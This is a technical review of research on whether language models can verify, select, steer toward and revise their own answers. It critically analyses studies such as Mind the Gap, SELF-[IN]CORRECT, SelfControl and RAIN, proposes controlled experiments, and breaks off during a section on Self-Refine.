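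Like AUROC, verifier gain can exaggerate the benefit of a verifier when it pools different problems, as it does in this study. For example, a solver that is always right on one problem and right 20% of the time on another has an overall accuracy of 60%. If the verifier accepts every answer to the easy problem and a random half of the answers to the hard one, pooled precision is $1.1/1.5 = 73.3\%$, an apparent gain of 13.3 points. But resampling until the verifier accepts an answer doesn't improve the solver's accuracy, because accepted answers to the hard problem are still right only 20% of the time.

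Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by running rejection sampling, with up to ten attempts per problem, on all 144 pairings of 12 post-trained models. Predicted gains correlated with actual gains, more closely after ten attempts than after three. Verifier gain therefore seems useful for comparing pairs of models, though it may overstate how many points a pair would gain in practice.

### When the solver verifies its own answers

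The full study covers 37 models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. These include base and post-trained versions of Llama3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and distilled DeepSeek models. The nine benchmarks include competition and grade-school mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. Each verifier reasoned about an answer before calling it correct or incorrect. Lu and colleagues compared the gain when a model verified its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

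Among the 21 post-trained models, gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when they verified answers from other model families. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers. They also gained no more from self-verification than weaker solvers did. Lu and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer verifiers that "think differently" from the solver.

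This comparison doesn't isolate a bias towards one's own answers. A strong model's remaining errors are probably subtle, while many of the other families' answers come from weaker models that make more mistakes, and more obvious ones. Even an unbiased strong verifier would therefore have a larger gain on other families' answers. Comparing two judges on the same wrong answers removes this effect. For example, if Qwen3 accepted 70% of its own wrong answers and DeepSeek accepted 50% of those same answers, the subtlety of the errors couldn't explain the difference.

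But Qwen3 might be a more lenient judge of every model's answers. Such general leniency can be very large. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 verifiers on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level mathematics problems. Mathematicians labelled each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

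The benchmark reports both the ordinary average and the harmonic mean of two shares, right steps accepted and wrong steps rejected, so the shares themselves can be calculated. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of right steps and 86% of wrong ones. Only 61% of the steps it accepted were right, about 3 points more than the 58% of all steps that were right. GPT-4.1 hadn't written any of these solutions, so self-preference can't explain its leniency. GPT-5 accepted at most about 21% of wrong steps, although it had written some of the solutions. Its score pools its own solutions with those of the other two models, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was more lenient with its own.

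Lu and colleagues tested more directly for something like self-preference. They used a separate model that turns texts into vectors to measure how similar two models' solutions were, then compared this with how the models judged each other. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Better answers can't explain this, because the acceptance rate covered only answers that were wrong according to the answer key. Across model families, the gain from verification also fell as similarity rose.

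However, the solutions may resemble each other in their mistakes rather than their style. Two models that have learned the same falsehood will often write similar solutions containing the same error, and each will accept the other's. Two strong models will also tend to agree because both are usually right, and their remaining errors will be hard to spot. As a check, the researchers replaced the similarity score with the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text, adjusted for how predictable each solver's texts generally are. Verifiers again accepted more wrong answers when this probability was higher. The gain again fell across families, but within families it rose very slightly.

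An experimenter could separate the two explanations, style and shared mistakes, by having a third model rewrite wrong solutions in a different style while keeping every mistake. If the solver then rejected more of its own wrong solutions, and other judges didn't, style would be part of the problem. If nothing changed, shared mistakes would be the better explanation. The evidence so far supports using a dissimilar verifier, which helps under either explanation, but it doesn't establish that models favour their own style when judging whether an answer is right.

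### What post-training changed in Qwen models

Lu and colleagues also compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Some of this gain probably comes from familiarity with the format, because every model had to follow the same instructions and put its answer in a box, without solved examples.

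In both families, the post-trained models gained less from verifying their own answers than the base models did. They accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. Their gains rose substantially when they verified answers from other families, especially for Qwen3. Lu and colleagues attribute these changes to reinforcement learning for reasoning, though the released models also went through other post-training stages.

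The improvement on other families' answers is clearer evidence about the ability to evaluate than the fall in self-verification gains, because the base and post-trained verifiers judged mostly the same answers from other families. But the study treats a base model and its post-trained version as different families, so the post-trained Qwen3 verifiers judged answers from the Qwen3 base models, while the Qwen3 base verifiers judged answers from the post-trained ones. The base models' answers contain more errors, which gives the post-trained verifiers more to gain. Post-training may also have taught the models to follow the verification instructions, not just to evaluate better. Even so, the fall in self-verification gains doesn't mean that post-trained models are worse judges in general.

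They attribute the fall to reasoning models already checking their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already found and fixed the errors it can recognise, asking it to verify the final answer will add little.

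Spontaneous checking can use up the gain from self-verification only if the later check largely repeats the earlier one, which can happen because the solver and the verifier have the same blind spots. Take the weak solver from the table, with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the solver applies this check before it answers, its accuracy rises from 60% to 69.2%. A second check that always gives the same verdicts adds nothing, but one that has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently adds another 7.9 points.

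The explanation is plausible for Qwen3 but doesn't fit Qwen2.5, whose solutions almost never contained the phrases even though post-training reduced its self-verification gain too. Something else must have caused that reduction, perhaps that the remaining errors were fewer or subtle. A search for phrases also can't show whether a check changed the answer, since a model can write "wait" and carry on as before. A better test would run Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. If spontaneous checking is the cause, the gain from self-verification should be larger with thinking off, including on problems where the model is equally accurate in both modes.

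### Base models that filter their own answers

For base models, the most extensive study is *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, mostly on mathematics, with four solved examples in the prompt. Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem and judged each one once. In one method, the model wrote a short justification and a score from 1 to 10. In another, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "Correct" and "Incorrect". They then kept the highly rated solutions and measured how much more accurate these were than the full set.

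They call this difference the generation-verification gap. It resembles verifier gain but compares solutions to the same problem before averaging over problems, so differences in difficulty between problems can't inflate it. They also compute a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a perfect verifier could add 10 points, so an improvement of 2 points is a relative gap of 20%.

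For the Qwen-2 base models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the results were:

| Model size | Accuracy | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score | Gap, probability of "Correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% | 3.4 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% | 5.3 points |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% | 4.7 points |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% | 2.4 points |

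The written-score columns use solutions that scored at least 8, and the last column uses the 20% of solutions to each problem with the highest probability of "Correct". Song and colleagues report that with a suitable method, such as written scores, the relative gap grows steadily with pretraining compute. The pattern holds for most of their models, but in Qwen-1.5 the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 4-billion-parameter one. The absolute gap shows no clear trend.

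The relative gap can grow with model size even if larger models are no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Suppose that every model accepts 90% of its right solutions and 60% of its wrong ones. A model that solves a problem 11% of the time would then have a relative gap of 5% on it, and a model that solves it 75% of the time would have a relative gap of 27%, because more of the solutions it accepts are right. The smallest and largest Qwen-1.5 models have roughly these accuracies on grade-school problems, and their relative gaps with written scores were −0.1% and 15%, so better solving alone could produce growth of this size.

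But a larger model has to be a better judge to keep the same acceptance rates, because its errors are probably subtler. Song and colleagues found evidence for this when they had models judge each other's solutions. The generation-verification gap grew with the size of the verifier when the solver was fixed, so larger base models were better judges of the same solutions. The gap shrank as the solver grew and the verifier stayed the same. In self-verification, the solver and verifier are the same model, so they grow together and the two effects partly cancel out.

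Much of the apparent conflict between *Mind the Gap* and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* therefore comes from the choice of measure. In *Mind the Gap*, only the relative gap grows with model size. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports the absolute gain, which does not grow steadily in either paper. Another experiment in *Mind the Gap* supports the explanation based on spontaneous checking. After the researchers trained Qwen-1.5 models on solutions the models had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, because the models' answers already reflected their own judgement and applying it again added little.

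How the verdict is read matters a great deal for base models. In Song and colleagues' results, Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters had a gap of 3.4 points when they used the probability of "Correct", against 0.6 for written scores. They name this model as an example of very small models that can't improve themselves, but it seems to have had some ability to judge its solutions that it couldn't express in writing. Using probabilities isn't always better. For the Qwen-1.5 base model with 14 billion parameters, the fifth of solutions with the highest probability of "Correct" were 5.6 points less accurate than the full set. The probabilities tended to rank wrong solutions above right ones to the same problem, while written scores still gave a gap of 1.7 points.

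Combining methods can help. Song and colleagues checked solutions in three ways, using the probability, a written yes-or-no verdict and a written score. When they kept only the solutions that passed all three checks, the gap for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was 3.7 points, compared with at most 2.5 for any check alone. The verdicts from different methods correlate only weakly, so each can catch errors that the others miss, even though they all come from the same model.

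The gap also depends on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Qwen-2 gaps stayed below 1 point at every model size. A model that hasn't learned a fact can't use it to check its answer. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, only the largest of the Qwen-2 base models had a useful gap, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual recall.

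In the Sudoku experiment, Song and colleagues also compared base and tuned models. The Qwen-2 base model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points by filtering its solutions. The tuned version solved 8.2% and gained 23 points. At 7 billion parameters, neither version gained anything. So at the larger size, tuning seems to have improved verification without improving solving, though the base model already got most of the benefit of filtering. They also looked for the growth in the relative gap among tuned models, and found it in the three Llama-2 chat models but not in the tuned versions of Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5. They had expected less regular results, since developers train these models in different ways, sometimes on answers the models have already filtered.

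### Choosing the best of several answers

A model that has to give one reply must pick a single answer. This is a stricter test of its judgement than filtering, which can keep many answers to a problem. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers to each question, then showed them together to the same model in one prompt and asked it to choose the best. They compared the chosen answers with answers drawn at random from the same set. A positive difference means the model's choices were better than random.

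Across 14 models tested on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and open-ended instructions, only two improvements were statistically significant, both on trivia. The base version of LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1. The stronger models mostly had small positive differences.

Their results also allow a direct comparison of base and tuned models. On grade-school mathematics and trivia, the differences in percentage points were:

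| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, tuned | Trivia, base | Trivia, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.6 | −2.8 | −16.9 | −0.1 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.0 | −5.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | +2.2 | −5.9 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | −3.6 | +1.0 | −2.3 | +0.6 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | +1.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Jiang and colleagues expected tuned models to choose better, since instruction-tuning data includes many classification tasks. The table shows no overall advantage. Tuning seems to help the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model, but it hurts all three LLaMA-2 models on mathematics. The trivia results for LLaMA-3 70B are somewhat suspect, because the tuned and untuned versions have identical scores, both rising from 64.2% to 65.3%.

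A model that knew nothing about the answers would choose at random and score zero on average, so a lack of information can't explain the large negative scores. Formatting may be part of the cause, because an unusable reply counted as choosing the worst answer. The researchers report that such replies were usually below 5%, which is too few to explain the smallest LLaMA-2 base model's loss of 16.9 points unless that model was a clear exception. More examples in the prompt and written reasoning did little to help the LLaMA-2 chat models.

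The sampled answers may also have differed little in quality. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, even a perfect judge can do no better than picking at random. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which gives less variety than a temperature of 1. The score from always picking the best answer in each set would show how much improvement the models missed.

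Another experiment suggests that models struggle in large part because their own mistakes are plausible. The researchers replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided the wrong mathematics answers by 100. Models then chose much better on trivia and better on mathematics. They could follow the instruction to choose, but couldn't reliably reject the kind of wrong answer they produce themselves. This fits the idea of shared blind spots, though another model's ordinary mistakes would have been a fairer comparison than answers obviously out of place.

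Two models of a different type, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, improved most clearly, gaining between 4.2 and 6.0 points on trivia and truthfulness. Their pretraining included filling in missing stretches of text, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that pretraining on next-token prediction alone may be partly responsible for the other models' poor choices. But both Flan models were also instruction-tuned on a large collection of tasks, which may have taught them to choose between options in a way that chat tuning did not. Their results therefore can't show whether pretraining or tuning made the difference.

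## Steering a model with its own verdict

Steering uses the model's verdict on its own output while the model is still writing, to change what it writes next. It can therefore lead to answers that ordinary sampling would rarely produce, whereas choosing among finished answers can only return one the model has already written. Steering also depends more on the verdict, because a wrong verdict affects the text itself as well as which answer is chosen.

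Large base models can give useful feedback of this kind, at least when the fault is visible in the text, as it is in harmful replies. The evidence comes from a method that searches over possible continuations. Another method, SelfControl, changes the model's activations instead. Its developers tested it only on tuned models, and the way it works gives reasons to doubt that it would suit many base models.

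### How SelfControl works

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, turn a yes-or-no question about an answer into a change in the model's activations. The method needs no labelled examples and doesn't alter the weights. To make a model less toxic, it works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt and writes one or more answers.
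2. The researchers append a question to each answer, such as "Was the last response toxic?", and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. These give a score $S$, which is high when the model leans towards the desired label.
3. They take the answer with the highest score and compute the gradient of $S$ with respect to the activations at the prompt's tokens. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to those activations raises $S$ fastest.
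4. They add a multiple of the gradient to the activations and generate a new answer. They try different step sizes until an answer scores higher than the old one by a set margin, and stop if no step size achieves this.
5. They repeat the process from the changed activations, then generate the final answer.

The score is

$$S = \text{sigmoid}\big(\log P(\text{desired}) - \log P(\text{undesired})\big) = \frac{P(\text{desired})}{P(\text{desired}) + P(\text{undesired})}$$

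For the toxicity question, the desired label is "No". The score is P(True) with different label words, so a base model can get a high score even when it is about to write something other than a label.

SelfControl is slow because it generates and scores several answers for every prompt. In one comparison, it increased the running time from 5.8 to 54.6 seconds. Cai and colleagues therefore also trained a prefix, a set of artificial tokens that go before the prompt at every layer. They ran SelfControl on 100 prompts to collect up to 800 examples of steered activations, discarded those where the score had hardly risen or the activations had grown too large, and trained the prefix to reproduce the rest. The prefix steers the model on new prompts without a question, a gradient or a search, and adds almost nothing to the running time. But this method no longer checks whether the new answer scores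 better.

### Results on tuned models

All the models in the 2024 experiments were chat or instruct versions, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For toxicity, Cai and colleagues had them continue prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Llama-2-7b chat | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3.1-8b instruct |
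|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.394 |
| Instruction to be polite | 0.415 | 0.452 | 0.497 |
| Contrast vector | 0.410 | 0.401 | 0.310 |
| SelfControl | 0.285 | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| SelfControl, prefix version | 0.314 | 0.259 | 0.259 |

The contrast vector is the difference between the activations for a prompt that demands polite language and one that encourages rude language. It uses no verdict, and on Llama-3.1 it did as well as SelfControl. Telling the models to be polite made two of the three more toxic, perhaps because they follow instructions poorly when completing text. So a model's verdict can help steer it where a plain instruction fails, which would be useful for base models if their verdicts were good enough.

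SelfControl raised Mistral's accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) from 26.6% to 37.3%, while the prefix version reached only 27.1%. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning reached 35.0% without any self-evaluation, and chain-of-thought decoding, which tries several first tokens, reached 42.0%. Some of the steered solutions in Cai and colleagues' examples open with phrases like "Let's break this down step by step", so part of the gain may come from bringing out the same style of reasoning as the prompt.

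The other results are uneven. A system prompt worked better than SelfControl at reducing each of five emotions, including anger and fear, in Llama-2-7b chat's replies. On requests from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the steered reply to the original 53.6% of the time for harmlessness and 50.8% for helpfulness. With about 250 prompts of each kind, the standard error is around 3 percentage points, so neither figure is clearly different from 50%.

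SelfControl eliminated leaks of private email addresses. After five examples of such leaks, the unsteered model gave the complete correct address 58 times and the correct domain 99 times, while the steered model never gave either. But both counts would also be zero if steering had made the replies incoherent.

### A random direction worked almost as well

In the most revealing experiment, Cai and colleagues replaced the gradient with a random vector, which had nothing to do with the verdict, but still searched for the step size that gave the best score. Toxicity on Llama-2 fell to 0.264, lower than the 0.285 reached with the gradient. On Mistral it fell to 0.296, compared with 0.282 with the gradient, so the random vector achieved about 90% of the gradient's reduction.

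The random vector is very unlikely to have pointed in the right direction by luck. At each token, the activations of Llama-2-7b in a given layer consist of 4,096 numbers. Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} \approx 0.012 \quad \text{for } n = 4096,$$

where 1 means the same or the opposite direction and 0 means perpendicular. A random vector is therefore almost perpendicular to the gradient.

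One explanation is that most of the benefit comes from using the model's score to select an answer. Each change to the activations produces a different answer, and the search accepts one that the model scores more highly. Suppose a random change makes the answer less toxic half the time. With four attempts, at least one will be less toxic 94% of the time, and a perfect judge would find it. A judge that guessed would still pick a less toxic answer only half the time. If this explanation is right, SelfControl resembles the selection methods in the previous section, but varies the answers by altering activations.

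Another explanation is that disturbing the activations reduces toxicity by itself. The prompts invite offensive continuations, and a model that processes them less accurately may produce text about a harmless subject instead. Cai and colleagues report only toxicity for this experiment, so it's unclear whether the answers remained fluent and relevant. Two further controls would separate the explanations. One would select by score among samples generated with unchanged activations, and the other would change the activations randomly without selecting among the samples.

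The gradient does seem to help in a simpler test, in which Llama-2-13b chat classified statements such as "Paris is in France" as true or false after two examples. When the researchers applied the first gradient, without any repeated rounds, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 97.7%. On negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", it only rose from 55.8% to 55.9%, possibly because a model that handles negation badly also gives bad verdicts about it, so a gradient based on those verdicts doesn't help.

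### What the gradient follows

Write $d$ for the difference between the log-probabilities of the desired and undesired labels. Since $S$ is the sigmoid of $d$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_H S = S(1-S)\,\nabla_H d$$

where $H$ stands for the activations at the prompt's tokens. The direction of the step depends only on $\nabla_H d$, and the factor $S(1-S)$ only changes its length. This factor is 0.25 when $S$ is 0.5, but it falls to 0.09 at 0.9, 0.0099 at 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.999. An answer that already scores 0.999 therefore produces a gradient about 250 times shorter than one that scores 0.5, if $\nabla_H d$ is the same.

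It makes sense to leave a good answer alone. But the factor is just as small when $S$ is close to 0, so an answer that the model confidently judges toxic would also produce hardly any change. This would happen often with tuned models, which tend to give extreme probabilities.

The pseudocode that Cai and colleagues published avoids the problem by dividing each token's gradient by the gradient's length. Suppose that $\nabla_H d$ has two components, 3 and 4. At $S = 0.5$ the gradient of $S$ is (0.75, 1), and at $S = 0.99$ it is (0.0297, 0.0396). After the division, both become (0.6, 0.8). The division keeps only the gradient's direction, and the step-size search sets how far to move.

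The division also discards information about the gradient's size. If the verdict hardly depends on the activations at some token, the gradient there is close to zero, but the division scales it up to the same length as all the others. If a model's verdict did not depend on the answer, most of the gradient might come from incidental features of the wording, and the step would still be full length.

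### Moving towards "Yes" or towards a better answer

The gradient is also computed for a fixed answer. It gives a change in the model's reading of the prompt that would make the model judge *the same answer* more favourably. For example, if the model read the prompt as a joke between friends, an insulting reply could seem less toxic. Steering works only if the change also makes the model write a better new answer.

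A simplified model shows when this is likely. Let $q$ be the internal signal of quality, and let $a$ be the model's inclination to give the desired label whatever the text. Suppose that

$$d = a + kq$$

where $k$ is how strongly the signal influences the verdict, as in the earlier formula. If steering can change $a$ and $q$ independently, the gradient of $d$ is $(1, k)$. A step of length 1 along it then has these effects:

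| Influence of quality on the verdict ($k$) | Change in $q$ | Change in $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The score rises in every case, but quality rises substantially only when the verdict depends on quality. With $k = 0$, a step of length 5 raises $d$ from 0 to 5 and $S$ from 0.5 to 0.993, which makes the model more likely to say "Yes" but doesn't change quality at all.

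Rescoring the new answer is a safeguard if the unmodified model does it, because that model hasn't become more likely to say "Yes". Cai and colleagues use the unmodified model's scores to select training data for the prefix, and their pseudocode appears to use them in the step-size search too. But when $k$ is 0, the unmodified model's scores don't depend on quality either. The search would then accept some answers and reject others without improving the answers on average.

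The Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 base models gave almost the same verdicts on correct and corrupted mathematics solutions, so their verdicts would give neither the gradient nor the search useful information about correctness. The Qwen base models could judge those solutions, which makes them better candidates for steering, though a model that is too lenient with its own mistakes would still get little help from its own verdict.

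A model's verdict on its answer can also depend on the trait named in the question and not on whether the answer is good. Cai and colleagues appended the question "Are you fearless?" to make Llama-2's replies less fearful. When the prompt describes standing near a dam that might burst, the steered model welcomes the reader to an elite special forces company. When the prompt is a complaint that somebody has used a favourite mug and left it dirty, the model steered towards calm offers advice on recovering a lost mug. Both replies are less fearful or angry than the originals, but they misunderstand the situation, and a question about fear or anger gives the model no reason to mark them down for that.

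Gradient steering can work without a verdict. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to find the tokens that most push a model towards a preferred output over a dispreferred one, then builds steering vectors from them. It reports a 13.22% improvement in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This method could in principle steer a model that can't state a verdict, but somebody has to choose the preferred output, so the feedback no longer comes from the model.

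### Searching and rewinding with RAIN

The best evidence on base models comes from a method that does not modify the model's activations. In *RAIN* (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference; Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the model explores several continuations of a reply, judges them, and goes back before committing to one.

The model samples several short continuations of the text written so far. RAIN follows one of them and prompts the model to classify the reply up to that point as harmful or harmless. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1. The model then samples further continuations from there, and RAIN stores the scores and returns to the starting point. After repeated explorations, RAIN keeps the continuation it has visited most often and starts again from the longer text.

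At each branch, RAIN follows the continuation with the highest value of

$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $v$ is the average score of the texts that begin with this continuation, $p$ is the probability the model gave it, $n$ is how many times RAIN has visited it, and $N$ is the total visits to all the alternatives. The constant $c$, which Li and colleagues set to 2, determines how much the search favours probable but little-explored continuations.

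When RAIN scores a continuation, it also partly updates the scores of others with similar meanings, as measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors. Suppose that one continuation has a probability of 0.8, three visits and an average score of −1, while another has a probability of 0.1, no visits and a score of +1 carried over from a similar continuation. Their totals are −0.31 and 1.35, so RAIN follows the second even though the language model was much less likely to write it.

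A base model might always choose option A whatever the text. Li and colleagues guard against this by asking twice, swapping the labels the second time, and averaging the scores. A model that always chose A would give +1 once and −1 once, which average to 0. In the example, the totals would then be 0.69 and 0.35, and RAIN would follow the more probable continuation. With such a judge, RAIN produces roughly what the model would have written anyway. SelfControl could still take a full-length step in an arbitrary direction if the resulting answer scored high enough.

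### Results for base models by size

Li and colleagues tested the base versions of LLaMA and LLaMA-2 on questions likely to provoke harmful replies, with GPT-4 as the judge of harmlessness. They also measured how often the models' own verdicts agreed with GPT-4:

| Base model | Accuracy of verdicts | Harmless replies, ordinary generation | Harmless replies, RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
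| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 97.0% |

Ten human evaluators also judged 89.5% of LLaMA-2 13B's replies harmless with ordinary generation and 96.6% with RAIN. Verdict accuracy rose further in larger models, to 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. On GPT-neo, an older family of base models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, RAIN did no better than ordinary generation. RAIN also made the smaller LLaMA models slightly less helpful, but this effect shrank in the larger ones.

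These results show that a large base model can supply the feedback that steers it. RAIN cut the 30-billion-parameter model's harmful replies by about 83%, without training or examples of good behaviour. Instruction data in pretraining is less likely to explain this result than it would be for a recent base model, as with the 2022 models of Kadavath and colleagues.

The evidence for the smallest models is weak. The published percentages suggest a test of about 200 questions. LLaMA 7B's improvement would then come from only ten more harmless replies, which is about one standard error if the two sets of replies are independent. RAIN might also make replies safer without the verdicts, because it settles on continuations that it has visited often. These tend to be the more probable ones, whereas ordinary sampling includes more unlikely text. Li and colleagues removed parts of the search to measure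 their effects, but they didn't test this explanation by replacing the model's verdicts with random ones.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues compare them with random guessing, but most of the replies are harmless to begin with. If they measured accuracy on ordinary replies, always answering "harmless" would be right for 82.2% of LLaMA 30B's replies, slightly more than LLaMA 30B itself judged correctly.

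A judge can also be useful despite low accuracy. If LLaMA-2 13B recognised all its harmful replies but also rejected 43% of the harmless ones, its accuracy would be about 61%, as in the table, yet every reply it accepted would be harmless. Something like this might explain why RAIN removed about 81% of this model's harmful replies, nearly as large a share as it removed for the 30-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy was 81%. An AUROC for replies to the same question would show how well each model ranks them.

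### Why search did better than selection

Li and colleagues also had the models write 500 complete replies to each question and choose one using their own verdicts. This raised the share of harmless replies from 82.2% to 88.1% for LLaMA 30B, where RAIN reached 97.0%. For LLaMA-2 7B the share rose from 81.2% to 81.7%, and for LLaMA 7B it stayed at 64.4%. RAIN was also much faster, taking about four times as long as ordinary generation on the larger models, while generating 500 samples takes 500 times as long.

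The 30-billion-parameter model's improvement is further evidence that its verdicts can distinguish between its own replies, since the choice would be random if every reply got the same verdict. The two smaller models' verdicts seem to carry little information about harm.

Li and colleagues attribute RAIN's advantage to the huge number of possible replies, which random sampling can't cover. That is probably part of the reason, but the way the two methods use the verdict may matter too. If the model only chooses between "harmful" and "harmless" under both label orders, a complete reply can score only −1, 0 or +1. Many of the 500 replies will tie for first, and the verdict gives no basis for choosing among them. RAIN averages the scores of many texts that share a beginning, so its values can fall between these three scores and are less sensitive to a single bad verdict. Averaging doesn't correct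 errors that the model makes consistently, such as labelling a certain kind of dangerous advice "harmless".

### Base and tuned models on the same task

One experiment compares a base model with tuned versions of it. Li and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B the opening of a film review and used RAIN to steer the continuation towards a positive opinion. They did the same with Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two instruction-tuned models built from LLaMA 7B:

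| Model | Positive reviews, ordinary generation | Positive reviews, RAIN | Share of the other reviews eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, base | 62.1% | 82.1% | 53% |
| Alpaca 7B, tuned | 72.5% | 94.4% | 80% |
| Vicuna 7B, tuned | 64.4% | 89.1% | 69% |

The base model gained 20 points, so even a 7-billion-parameter base model can give useful feedback when the question is easy enough, though its verdicts on harm had been close to useless. Film reviews and their ratings are common in web text, so pretraining probably teaches a model a lot about which words go with a positive opinion.

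Tuning made RAIN more effective, but the comparison can't show why. The tuned models may have given better verdicts or generated more positive continuations for the search to find. Having LLaMA write while Vicuna judges, and then swapping their roles, could separate these explanations.

Sentiment and harm are also easier to judge than correctness. A reader can often recognise an angry review or instructions for a crime from the words alone, but finding an error in a proof requires following the argument. Li and colleagues report truthfulness results only for LLaMA-2-chat 13B, a tuned model, whose share of truthful answers rose from 69.2% to 74.1%. Their results for base models therefore don't show that a base model could steer itself towards correct answers.

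### A direct test

A direct test of SelfControl on base models would start by measuring how well the model's verdict separates better answers from worse ones. The experimenters would sample twenty answers to each prompt from a base model, have them graded independently, and compute the AUROC of $S$ among answers to the same prompt. They would do the same for the tuned version, giving both models the question in plain text and also in the format that suits each best. With Olmo 3's checkpoints, they could repeat this after each stage of training.

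They would then steer each model under six conditions, with the same number of generated answers in every condition that uses selection:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | The starting point |
| Ordinary samples, best score chosen | Selection alone |
| Random direction, fixed step | Disturbance alone |
| Random direction, step chosen by score | Selection and disturbance together |
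| Gradient, fixed step | The direction alone |
| Gradient, step chosen by score | The whole method |

The prompts should cover both visible faults, such as toxic language, and hidden ones, such as mathematical errors. An independent grader would have to measure quality, because $S$ can rise without the answers improving. The test would also need to be larger than the early ones. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of good answers, with the usual statistical thresholds, takes roughly 900 prompts per condition if the conditions use different prompts, and usually fewer if they share them.

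If the gradient matters, the whole method should do better than a random direction with the same selection. If only the score matters, the two should do equally well, and both should improve as the AUROC rises. In a base model whose AUROC is near 0.5, the whole method should raise $S$, but quality should be no better than with random disturbance.

The last step would be to repair a base model's verdict without changing how it writes answers. The experimenters could give the model the short YES-or-NO fine-tune that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, then switch the added LoRA matrices on while it judges an answer and off while it writes one. If steering then improved the model's answers when it hadn't before, that would show that the model could already write better answers and that its verdict had been the obstacle.

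## Asking a model to revise its answer

Revision is easy to try on any model because it needs only text, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations or token probabilities. But revision requires the model to do much more than choose between "Yes" and "No". The model writes an answer, then a critique of that answer, and then a new answer with the critique in its prompt.

### The loop and its demands

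Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, developed the best-known version of this loop. Given a request $x$, a model $M$ writes a draft $y_0$. Each round then has two steps:

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

The model writes feedback $f_t$ on its latest draft $y_t$, then a new draft $y_{t+1}$. The prompts for these two steps, $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{refine}}$, contain worked examples. The second prompt also includes all earlier drafts and feedback, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the model indicates in its feedback that the draft is good enough. For example, if the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ one at a time, the model might write in its feedback that this is slow and suggest the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which it then uses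 in the next draft.

Instruction tuning probably helps with some parts of this loop more than others:

| What the model must do | Likely effect of instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | Helps if the model has the signal but can't express it, and does little if it lacks the signal |
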